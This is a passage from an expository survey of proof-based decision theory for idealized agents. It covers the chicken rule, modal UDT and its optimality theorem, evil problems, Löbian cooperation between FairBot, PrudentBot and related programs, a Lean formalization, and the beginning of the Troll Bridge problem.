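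Checking ∞ first amounts to the chicken rule because U() never returns ∞. PA proves "if A() = a then U() = ∞" only if it proves A() ≠ a, so the agent in effect starts on each action by checking whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If PA proves this for any action, the agent takes an action that PA has proved it won't take. Slepnev's agent would act as soon as it found such a proof, whereas this one finishes its comparison and takes the highest-numbered action with the value ∞. In a sound system neither agent ever finds such a proof, so the difference doesn't matter.

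When the first-checked utility is a real maximum, a yes can mean either that PA has proved the agent won't take the action or that the action really yields the maximum. This gives a weaker form of the rule, which is enough to secure the best payoff but doesn't exclude every spurious value, as the third row of the table shows. Soares and Fallenstein's own agent searches for the best outcome first, and they credit Benson-Tilsen with the argument that it reliably finds the best policy when it reasons about itself.

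### What "the only way to win" assumes

The paper's section on these results is titled "Playing chicken is the only way to win". "Only" refers to the possible search orders of this one algorithm, which keeps the first utility it can prove for each action and then compares those utilities. It doesn't cover every agent that decides by proof. For example, the lemma doesn't apply to Slepnev's 2010 agent, because that agent keeps searching after it finds a theorem for an action.

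The proof needs the oracle. Without it, PA couldn't prove that the agent keeps f(a) whenever A() ≠ a is provable, because the agent might run out of time or find another theorem first. The result therefore doesn't establish how an agent with a limited search would behave, although the five-and-ten problem shows that such an agent can also fail.

Transparency is a strong assumption. It fails in Slepnev's example, which offers an extra dollar for a proof that PA is inconsistent. It can also fail when the world contains another agent with an oracle, because PA may be unable to prove what that agent does. The assumption that payoffs depend only on the action excludes worlds that punish an agent for its code. Newcomb's problem satisfies both assumptions if the predictor works by calling A().

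These two assumptions about the world limit the positive results more than the negative ones. A search order that fails in some simple, transparent world can't be reliable across a larger class of worlds that includes it. But an agent that checks ∞ first is guaranteed to succeed only where both assumptions hold.

In worlds this simple, the agent could also avoid the problem by calculating what each possible policy would earn, without reasoning about its own output. Benson-Tilsen grants this, but he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Those agents have to reason about what follows if A() returns a particular output.

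### The author's reservations

Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule an "unappealing strategy", but he thinks his corollary gives "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may have no alternative. Such agents have access to everything that follows from what they believe. An agent with a provability oracle comes close to logical omniscience, because it can find out whether any given statement follows from PA.

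He expects similar trouble for agents that use probabilities. In one version of UDT, the agent has a probability distribution over complete theories of the world, each of which settles every statement. To evaluate a policy, it assumes that its algorithm always follows that policy and calculates the expected utility. But if it knows too much about its own probabilities, it may work out some of these expected utilities in advance and deduce that it won't take certain actions. It then has to evaluate those actions by conditioning on statements with probability 0.

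The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in the framework he considers, this may give such actions only an infinitesimal probability, one smaller than every positive fraction.

Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to develop theories of logical uncertainty, which describe how to reason without assuming that one knows all the consequences of one's beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein explain that such a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's full code without knowing what the program returns. It might then be able to consider what would happen if its own program returned something else, without starting from a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen says only that this "may offer" a coherent way to reason about such cases.

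When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed, and they weren't sure that it even makes sense to ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something other than its actual output.

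## Modal updateless decision theory: searching outcomes from best to worst

An agent that looks for proofs of the best outcome first doesn't need a separate chicken rule, and in small worlds you can calculate by hand what it does. The calculation uses provability logic, which keeps only the facts about what PA can prove and leaves out numbers and programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used this logic to study programs that read each other's source code before they play. *A primer on provability logic* credits Slepnev with proposing to restate his oracle agent in the same logic. The restated agent is modal UDT (logicians call operators like □ "modal").

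### Agents and worlds as formulas

Logicians call the system GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas are built from sentence letters, the false statement ⊥, the usual connectives and □. GL extends ordinary propositional logic with the basic facts about □ used to prove Löb's theorem, and with the theorem itself, written □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

An agent with two actions becomes a pair of formulas, one for "the agent takes action 1" and one for "the agent takes action 2", and GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. A decision problem becomes a list of formulas for the possible outcomes, from best to worst, and these formulas can contain the agent's. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simply runs the agent, the four conceivable outcomes have these formulas:

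- 1,001,000: ⊥ (this never happens)
- 1,000,000: the agent takes one box
- 1,000: the agent takes both boxes
- 0: ⊥

The agent's formulas can mention the outcomes only inside a □. This matches the earlier programs, where U() could run A(), but A() could only prove things about U(), because running U() would never end. Sevilla Molina, in *Modalized modal sentence*, calls a sentence modalized in p if every occurrence of p is inside a □. For example, □p ∧ q is modalized in p but not in q.

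The definitions are circular, since the action depends on the outcome and the outcome on the action. Some circular definitions don't have a unique solution. For example, p ↔ ¬p has none, and p ↔ p has two. The fixed-point theorem for GL shows that if F(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H without p for which GL proves H ↔ F(H), and that any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The theorem extends to lists of formulas, so a modal agent has exactly one behaviour in each modal decision problem.

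### Computing the behaviour level by level

The calculation assigns each formula a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Connectives work as usual at each level, and □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, including □⊥, as if PA proved everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, which it does not actually do. As the level increases, a formula without sentence letters can change its value only finitely often, because it contains only finitely many nested boxes. The value it settles on is its real truth value. PA proves the formula if it is true at all levels, including those that misdescribe PA.

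Modal UDT works as follows:

1. Take the best outcome. For each action in order, ask whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Return the first action for which the answer is yes.
2. If no action qualifies, do the same for the second-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If the search fails for every outcome, return a default action.

The formula "the agent takes action i" is true either if □(action i → outcome j) is true for some outcome j and the answer to every earlier question was no, or if i is the default action and the answer to every question was no. All the questions are inside boxes, so the answers at each level depend only on what happened at lower levels.

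In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent considers one-boxing before two-boxing:

| Level | First question answered yes | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does one-boxing yield 1,001,000? | One box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Does two-boxing yield 1,001,000? | Both boxes | 1,000 |
| 2 and above | Does one-boxing yield 1,000,000? | One box | 1,000,000 |

At level 0 every answer is yes, so the agent acts on the first question and takes one box. It gets only 1,000,000, which makes the answer to that question no at all higher levels. The agent didn't two-box at level 0, so at level 1 it is still vacuously true that two-boxing yields 1,001,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets 1,000, which makes the answer to the second question no at all levels above 1. From level 2 on, the first claim to get a yes is that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, which is true, so the agent actually takes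 one box.

PA can't prove that the agent takes only one box, because the agent takes both at level 1. The proof needs an axiom that excludes levels 0 and 1, such as ¬□□⊥, which states that PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent. Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule needed the same assumption when it had two actions.

### What becomes of the chicken rule

At the two lowest levels, this agent in effect plays chicken, without an explicit rule to do so. If PA proved that the agent would not take both boxes, then by explosion it would also prove that two-boxing yields 1,001,000. The agent would find that proof near the start of its search and take both boxes.

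The one exception, which Soares and Fallenstein allow for, is the harmless case where the search first reaches another action that also provably leads to the best outcome on the list.

In a five-and-ten problem whose only listed outcomes are 10 and 5, the exception arises in one order of the actions and not in the other. Suppose first that the agent considers taking the five before taking the ten:

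- At level 0, it asks whether taking the five yields 10, gets a yes, takes the five and gets 5.
- At level 1, the answer to that question is no. The agent asks whether taking the ten yields 10, gets a yes and takes the ten.
- The same happens at every higher level.

Since the agent takes the five at level 0, PA doesn't prove that it won't, so it proves no spurious conditional about the five. If the agent considers taking the ten first, it takes the ten at every level. PA then proves that the agent won't take the five, and also proves that taking the five would yield 10, or 0, or anything else. These theorems are as spurious as the one that misled the five-and-ten agent, but they don't affect this agent's choice, because its search has already stopped at a genuine proof of the best outcome.

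Including an outcome that never occurs, such as 1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem, removes the exception. No action can really lead to that outcome, so there is no action that PA can prove the agent won't take. The outcome serves the same purpose as the ∞ that Benson-Tilsen's agent had to check first in worlds without a highest utility.

### Searching over policies

The version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has the same two loops, but the inner loop goes through policies instead of actions. It searches for proofs that if A() returns a given policy, the world yields a given outcome.

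Soares and Fallenstein use a variant of their blackmail case to show why choosing policies is not enough without some account of logical consequences. In "retro blackmail", the blackmailer obtains the agent's original source code, and the agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides whether to release the virus. The agent ought to rewrite itself to refuse payment. But a causal decision theorist treats the stolen code's behaviour as independent of what it does now, so it won't rewrite itself. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid doing so. A version of causal decision theory that chooses whole policies refuses to pay in ordinary blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail.

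The proof-based agent doesn't need the chance to rewrite itself. In millions of dollars, its possible outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, and its policies are Pay and Refuse:

1. It looks for a proof that Pay yields 0. If A() returns Pay, the blackmailer's copy of the code pays as well, so the blackmailer releases the virus and the agent loses 100. There is no proof.
2. It looks for a proof that Refuse yields 0. If A() returns Refuse, so does the copy, and the blackmailer does nothing. There is a proof, and the agent refuses.

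Provability connects the agent to the stolen code, a link the causal graph leaves out. The first step also depends on the protection against spurious proofs, because a proof that the agent won't pay would make Pay look free.

The algorithm leaves much unsettled. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the lists of policies and observations are given. They also note that the algorithm needs a proof of a particular outcome, which it may not find if the world involves chance or contains other agents that search for proofs about this one. If several policies provably lead to the same outcome, the agent takes whichever comes first. The proofs therefore don't distinguish between two policies that differ only in their response to an observation that never occurs, even if one of the responses would be foolish.

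### An optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved in 2015 that modal UDT can do as well as any agent could on a large class of decision problems. These are the provably extensional problems, for which GL proves that if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. This formalizes the idea that in a fair problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent does. For every such problem, there is a true formula φ of provability logic, without sentence letters, such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

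The proof is short:

1. Each action leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. Let φ be the list of these facts.
2. Let a be the first action that leads to the best attainable outcome. PA with φ proves that a leads to it.
3. Suppose the search stops earlier, at action b and outcome v. The agent takes b, and because the extended system is sound, it gets v.
4. Then either v is better than the best attainable outcome, or b is an action before a that leads to the best attainable outcome. Both are impossible, so the search reaches a.

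A simple problem shows why PA alone may be too weak. Action 1 wins a prize if PA is consistent, and action 2 wins it otherwise. Action 1 is the right choice, but PA can't prove that it wins. If modal UDT uses PA and considers action 1 first, the calculation by levels shows that the agent takes action 2 and gets nothing. If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, the agent proves that action 1 wins and takes it.

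The theorem would be of little interest if φ always had to be a table of the correct payoffs, because the agent would only have to read off the answer. Fallenstein's sequel, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, proves a stronger version that a commenter had suggested. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory in a provably extensional problem, provided its proof system can prove what the rival does and gets there. According to a comment under the sequel, Fallenstein and Herreshoff simplified this further, so that the agent needs no axiom about the particular problem, only a strong enough statement of consistency. This statement has the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, with n boxes in a row, and excludes all levels below n. Every formula without sentence letters has settled on its real truth value by some level, so the agent can prove all the relevant facts if n is large enough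 for the problem.

### Evil problems

No single n is large enough for every problem. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone had argued that for any decision theory one can construct a fair problem in which it does badly and a very simple agent does well. Fallenstein restated the argument in provability logic. In the "evil" problem for a decision theory T, the outcome depends on what T would do in that same problem. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as T, and the best outcome otherwise.

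T cannot act differently from itself, so it never gets the best outcome. But the problem is provably extensional, because T's choice is fixed and every agent that takes a given action gets the same result. An agent that always takes some other action, without any reasoning, gets the best outcome.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem chooses an axiom after the problem is given, whereas an evil problem starts with an agent whose axioms are already fixed. Suppose that T is modal UDT with PA, and that there are two actions and two outcomes. T takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 at every level from 2 on. Modal UDT with the extra axiom ¬□□⊥ can prove that T takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. This stronger agent has an evil problem of its own.

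How much this counts against T depends on the comparison. A different agent in T's place may well do better. But if T itself had chosen differently, with the problem still calculating what T does, it would again have got the second-best outcome, so in this sense T made no mistake. A winner that has to work out T's choice also has an arguably unfair advantage, since it needs more proving power or computing time than T has. T could do equally well if it learned what the winner does. This is a reasonable defence against such a winner, but not against the agent that always takes action 2, which wins without working anything out.

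Randomness offers only partial protection. An agent that tosses a coin hidden from the world will sometimes avoid the action that the evil problem penalizes. But drnickbone's original argument covers this case with a problem that has at least three actions and rewards the one T gives the lowest probability.

### When the world makes predictions by proof

Provable extensionality holds automatically if the formulas for the outcomes mention the agent's action only outside boxes, as in a world that runs the agent and responds to the result. It can fail if the world contains a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent.

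LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found two simple worlds of this kind. In the first, the agent gets a prize if PA proves that it takes action a. In the second, it gets the prize if PA proves that it does not take a. An agent that always takes a wins in the first world, and one that never does wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both. At level 0 every □φ is true, so a decision theory whose formulas mention the world only inside boxes does the same thing in both worlds. If it takes a at level 0, PA can't prove in the second world that it doesn't, so it gets no prize there. If it doesn't take a at level 0, PA can't prove in the first world that it does, so it gets no prize there. A stronger proof system doesn't help, because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour at level 0.

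Fallenstein constructed a problem in which the fictitious levels mislead modal UDT more directly. Action 2 always yields a middling outcome. Action 1 yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it yields the worst. PA proves nothing false, so an agent that takes action 1 really gets the best outcome. Modal UDT with PA goes through these steps instead:

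- At level 0, it takes action 1. Everything is provable there, including that it won't take action 1, so it gets the worst outcome.
- At level 1, it acts on the vacuous claim that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and gets the middling one.
- From level 2 on, it takes action 2 because action 2 provably leads to the middling outcome.

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, so "if I take action 1, I get the worst outcome" is true at every level and PA proves it. This theorem doesn't come from a proof that the agent won't take action 1, since PA has no such proof. Nor does PA prove any other outcome for action 1. By the standard that Slepnev set for his oracle agent, each action has exactly one provable outcome and the agent chooses the better of the two. The trouble is that the outcome for action 1 describes only a fiction in which PA is inconsistent. (Modal UDT fails at the Troll Bridge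 for much the same reason.)

### Agent simulates predictor

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which being a better predictor seems to hurt a player. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise they get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, expects it to foresee their choice, and so writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1, the best reply to 9.

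The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the agent can trace the predictor's whole calculation. The word "predictor" doesn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. In a precise version, the predictor searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the agent takes one box. It fills the second box if it finds one and leaves the box empty otherwise. FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, uses the same rule to decide whether to cooperate. The agent is modal UDT with a provability oracle, so it has no length limit. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove its result, and the agent takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. A sound system therefore contains no proof that the agent takes one box, so the predictor leaves the second box empty and the agent gets 1,000.

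A program that consists of the single instruction to take one box gets 1,000,000, because the predictor easily finds the proof.

In this version the predictor only fails to find a proof. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a more evenly matched agent and predictor, each of whom in some sense knows what the other will do. It traces the problem to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Slepnev. The agent has more computing power, and the predictor has stronger axioms, which can prove that the agent's proof system is sound, as ZFC does for PA. The predictor could therefore conclude that the agent will take both boxes without repeating the agent's search. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes a version without length limits and credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. In that version, one side has a halting oracle and the other has an oracle one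 level higher, which can also answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

People disagree about whether the agent has made a mistake. Nesov complained early on that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision at all. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of posts on the subject, lists one by Chris Leong, who asks in the title whether the problem is "fair". It isn't by Fallenstein's definition, because two programs can take the same action and get different amounts. If one program takes one box immediately and another does so after a calculation too long for the predictor's proofs, the first gets 1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't cover this problem.

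That explains why the theorem doesn't cover this case, but it does little to excuse the agent. An evil problem penalizes particular code, whereas this predictor would fill the box for any agent it could prove to be a one-boxer. Any predictor that reasons about a program without running it to the end will treat some programs differently from others that do the same thing. A lack of computing power doesn't excuse the agent either, since the one-line program that wins has almost none. The agent would do better if it settled on one-boxing before it worked out the prediction. But modal UDT uses an oracle that answers questions about long proofs as readily as questions about short ones, so its search has no early stage at which the prediction is still unknown.

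## The Prisoner's Dilemma: a self-fulfilling proof that helps

A predictor in Newcomb's problem can make its reward depend on a proof that the agent will take one box. Similarly, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that read each other's source code, each player can cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that both will cooperate. In the version Critch uses, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

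An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but adding a comment to the code of one of them is enough to make them both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. FairBot relies on proof:

- If PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

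If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Each FairBot needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what a FairBot with a limited search does against itself, and at first none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

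The proof that they cooperate first appeared in an unpublished draft by Slepnev. It also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each line:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. (This is what the two programs do when they find a proof.)
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.)
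3. □(A and B) → (A and B). (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. A and B. (From line 3, by Löb's theorem.)

So both searches succeed, even if the two programs are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. For example, one FairBot can search in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because the proof in PA is also a proof in both systems. Slepnev's oracle agents were more fragile and could fail to cooperate merely because they checked their actions in different orders.

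Barasz and colleagues explain that two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Mutual defection might seem equally consistent, since two programs that found no proof would both defect. Critch and colleagues reverse the rule in CupodBot, which searches for proofs up to a given length and will "cooperate unless proof of defection". Their DupocBot, which will "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limited search. If the length limit is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate, while two CupodBots prove that they will defect, and do so, even though CupodBot seems kinder because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

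FairBot cooperates once it has proved that the other program will cooperate, even though defecting might seem to raise its payoff from 2 to 3. If the programs run in separate rooms, printing "defect" at that point has no causal effect on what the other prints. Critch argues that a program that exploited the proof this way would be a different program, and FairBot could not prove that this program cooperates. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

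### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give FairBot a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues think this is a fault, because much of the world resembles CooperateBot. They give the example of someone with a cold whose virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't. That person wouldn't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

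Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only in the stronger system. It defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA never proves that a statement has no proof in PA. The stronger system has the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it follows that PA doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates. That leaves the first test, where the Löbian argument applies as before. PrudentBot passes its own second test for the same reason as FairBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate, which they would not do if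 both tests used PA.

PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts toward the agent itself. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both.

Even PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, a program that cooperates only with those that provably cooperate with DefectBot would defect against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such a program to arise naturally, but its possibility prevents a simple definition of the optimal agent. They also say their theorems don't show that rational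 agents will cooperate in practice, since a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

### The same theorem with a good and a bad result

FairBot and the five-and-ten agent both make a statement true by acting on its proof, and in both cases the proof comes from Löb's theorem. But FairBot looks for a proof of a different kind of statement, that the other program cooperates. This statement isn't about what would happen if FairBot defected, and its proof doesn't use explosion. If PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate.

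The five-and-ten agent looks for a comparison between its own two actions, and explosion supplies the part that makes the five look better.

An agent can safely use some conditionals about its own actions. Critch and colleagues describe a program, CIMCIC, that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC cooperates because of this proof, it makes the condition true, so the opponent must cooperate too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which takes an action only if the action provably achieves its goal, is safe for the same reason.

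DIMCID, another of their programs, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Acting on this proof makes the first half false. Critch and colleagues expected DIMCID to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that it defects against every program if its length limit is large enough:

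1. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects, short enough to leave room for a few more lines.
2. By explosion, those lines prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects".
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if such a proof exists, DIMCID defects. By the limited-length form of Löb's theorem, it defects.

The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code. Against CooperateBot, the mistake happens to help DIMCID, because a lone defector gets 3. But DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too and each gets 1. This mistake is the closest counterpart to the five-and-ten problem among these programs.

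| Players | Statement the player tries to prove | Action if it succeeds | Explosion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | The opponent cooperates | Cooperate | No | Each gets 2 |
| Two CIMCICs | If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | Cooperate | No | Each gets 2 |
| Two CupodBots | The opponent defects | Defect | No | Each gets 1 |
| DIMCID against DupocBot | If I cooperate, the opponent defects | Defect | Yes | Each gets 1 |
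| Five-and-ten agent | Taking 5 yields more than taking 10 | Take 5 | Yes | Gets 5 instead of 10 |

The CupodBots avoid explosion and still get a bad result. They make no false comparison and prove only a true statement about each other, but each one defects because its rule is to defect when it proves that the other will.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

DupocBot and CupodBot search only proofs of limited length, so their behavior against copies of themselves follows from Critch's version of Löb's theorem, as does the choice of a five-and-ten agent with a limited search. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets the length limit. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.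 For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k.

The proof system must be able to represent computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. It must also be able to check its own proofs. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system must be able to prove, in at most E(n) symbols, that such a proof exists, where E is a computable function. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. Critch estimates, but does not prove, that E(n) is roughly proportional to n, because checking a proof mostly consists of comparing strings. If so, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

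The proof follows the ordinary one but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can prove that it does in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
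2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). For large k, it has at most f(k) symbols.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish ψ(k) itself. They form a single proof that covers every large k.
5. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. So for large k, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
6. By steps 1 to 3, p(k) is true.

So a finite search doesn't protect a program from Löbian effects unless the search is short, and a very short search also misses much simpler facts. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot with a limit of 10 characters, which cooperates with DefectBot because it can't prove within that limit that DefectBot defects. A billion characters would be plenty for that proof. Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate, and Levine lists finding an explicit bound as an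 open problem.

Checking every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so two DupocBots that happened to try the right proof first would cooperate almost immediately. The effect also works without certainty about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least 0.5 and the limit is large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

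### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions but doesn't prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in their code does not swap them inside the proof checker, so a statement and its mirror image might have shortest proofs of different lengths.

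Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem for a concrete proof system in which the symmetry is exact. It consists of PA and two extra symbols, one for each action. An added axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. The system includes this axiom in both orders, and the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then runs:

1. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. PA's own axioms don't contain these symbols, and the swap turns the added axiom into its other order.
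2. So a statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.
3. Swapping the actions throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot. By step 2, one program's search succeeds exactly when the mirrored search does.
4. DupocBot and CupodBot therefore take opposite actions against each other.
5. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because a sound system never leads it to cooperate with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

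Step 3 requires care because statements refer to a program by its code number, and an ordinary numeral stays the same when the action symbols are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name out of the action symbols, so that swapping the symbols turns the name into that of the mirrored program.

The result holds for every k, however small, and doesn't use Löb's theorem. The programs are looking for proofs that CupodBot cooperates and that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols, so both searches fail. The argument depends on this proof system treating the two actions exactly alike, so it doesn't settle the question for systems that don't.

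### Checking the results in Lean

The concrete system also allowed Duclaux and colleagues to replace Critch's estimate of how much work it takes to check proofs with a theorem that E(n) is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. This bound is much weaker than the linear one that Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is enough because the Löbian argument requires checking only proofs whose length is at most a power of log k, and the 16th power of that length is still far below k when k is large.

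Duclaux and colleagues formalized the whole framework in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of them for the polynomial bound. The kernel rejects any invalid proof the models write, but it can't check whether a definition means what was intended. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the ten definitions on which all their results depend, so that readers can check them.

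Their table of twelve programs has 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. They determine the result of 69, and for the other nine they prove what happens in each possible case. The results of these nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that another program's search fails. For example, one program defects only if it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the other program's search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails.

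If DupocBot found that proof, the system could prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of up to about k symbols. For any fixed length, the system can prove by a finite check that it contains no contradiction that short. But according to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether the proof can be about as short as the contradictions it excludes.

The same question affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that uses the same proof system and the same length limit for both tests. Two copies of it cooperate if there is a short enough proof that the failed search fails, and otherwise defect. Barasz and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a stronger proof system for the second test. For a program with a limited search,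 the natural counterpart would be a larger length limit for that test.

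## Troll Bridge: a proof that crossing is disastrous

Most of the misleading conditionals so far were proved by explosion. To prove in this way that taking the ten dollars yields 0, PA first has to prove that the agent won't take the ten dollars. If an agent could recognize this step, perhaps from the length of the proof, it could ignore any conditional whose proof depends on it. It might then not need the chicken rule.

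Sam Eisenstat, who worked on this question with others at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, found a conditional that defeats such tests. Its proof does not use the principle of explosion, yet it still leads an agent to reject the better action. The example later became known as Troll Bridge, after a story about an agent that proves a safe bridge would explode if the agent crossed it.

### Judging a conditional by the length of its proof

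In 2011, a commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed a length test of this sort. A conditional "if P then Q" would count as silly if PA could refute P or prove Q with a shorter proof than the conditional needs. The commenter also wondered whether any conditional that follows from the world program alone could count as serious, but guessed that not every serious conditional would have such a proof.

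At the workshop, Garrabrant proposed a similar idea as a conjecture. Suppose the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ". Then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning roughly that ψ would have happened if φ had been true. For example, "the second box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one.

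The idea is plausible because, by explosion, once PA has refuted φ, it can prove both "if φ then ψ" and "if φ then not ψ" in only a few more lines each. So if one of these proofs is much shorter than the other, the shorter one can't rely on a refutation of φ.

Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal, because there is no accepted definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence and any exact meaning of "much shorter" would be arbitrary. He also didn't specify the proof system, because he wanted to exclude counterexamples in which people reject ψ because of a very short proof of "if φ then not ψ" in a system stronger than PA, when there is no proof in PA itself. The participants expected to refute the conjecture easily, and began calling it the "Trolljecture" when their first attempts failed.

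### Where the chicken rule finds its alternatives

Fallenstein had already noticed something odd about the conditionals that the chicken rule produces. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms are true, and PA proves exactly the statements that are true in every model. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Other models contain extra "numbers", and in some of them an extra number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. The statement "PA is inconsistent" is true in such a model, although PA is really consistent.

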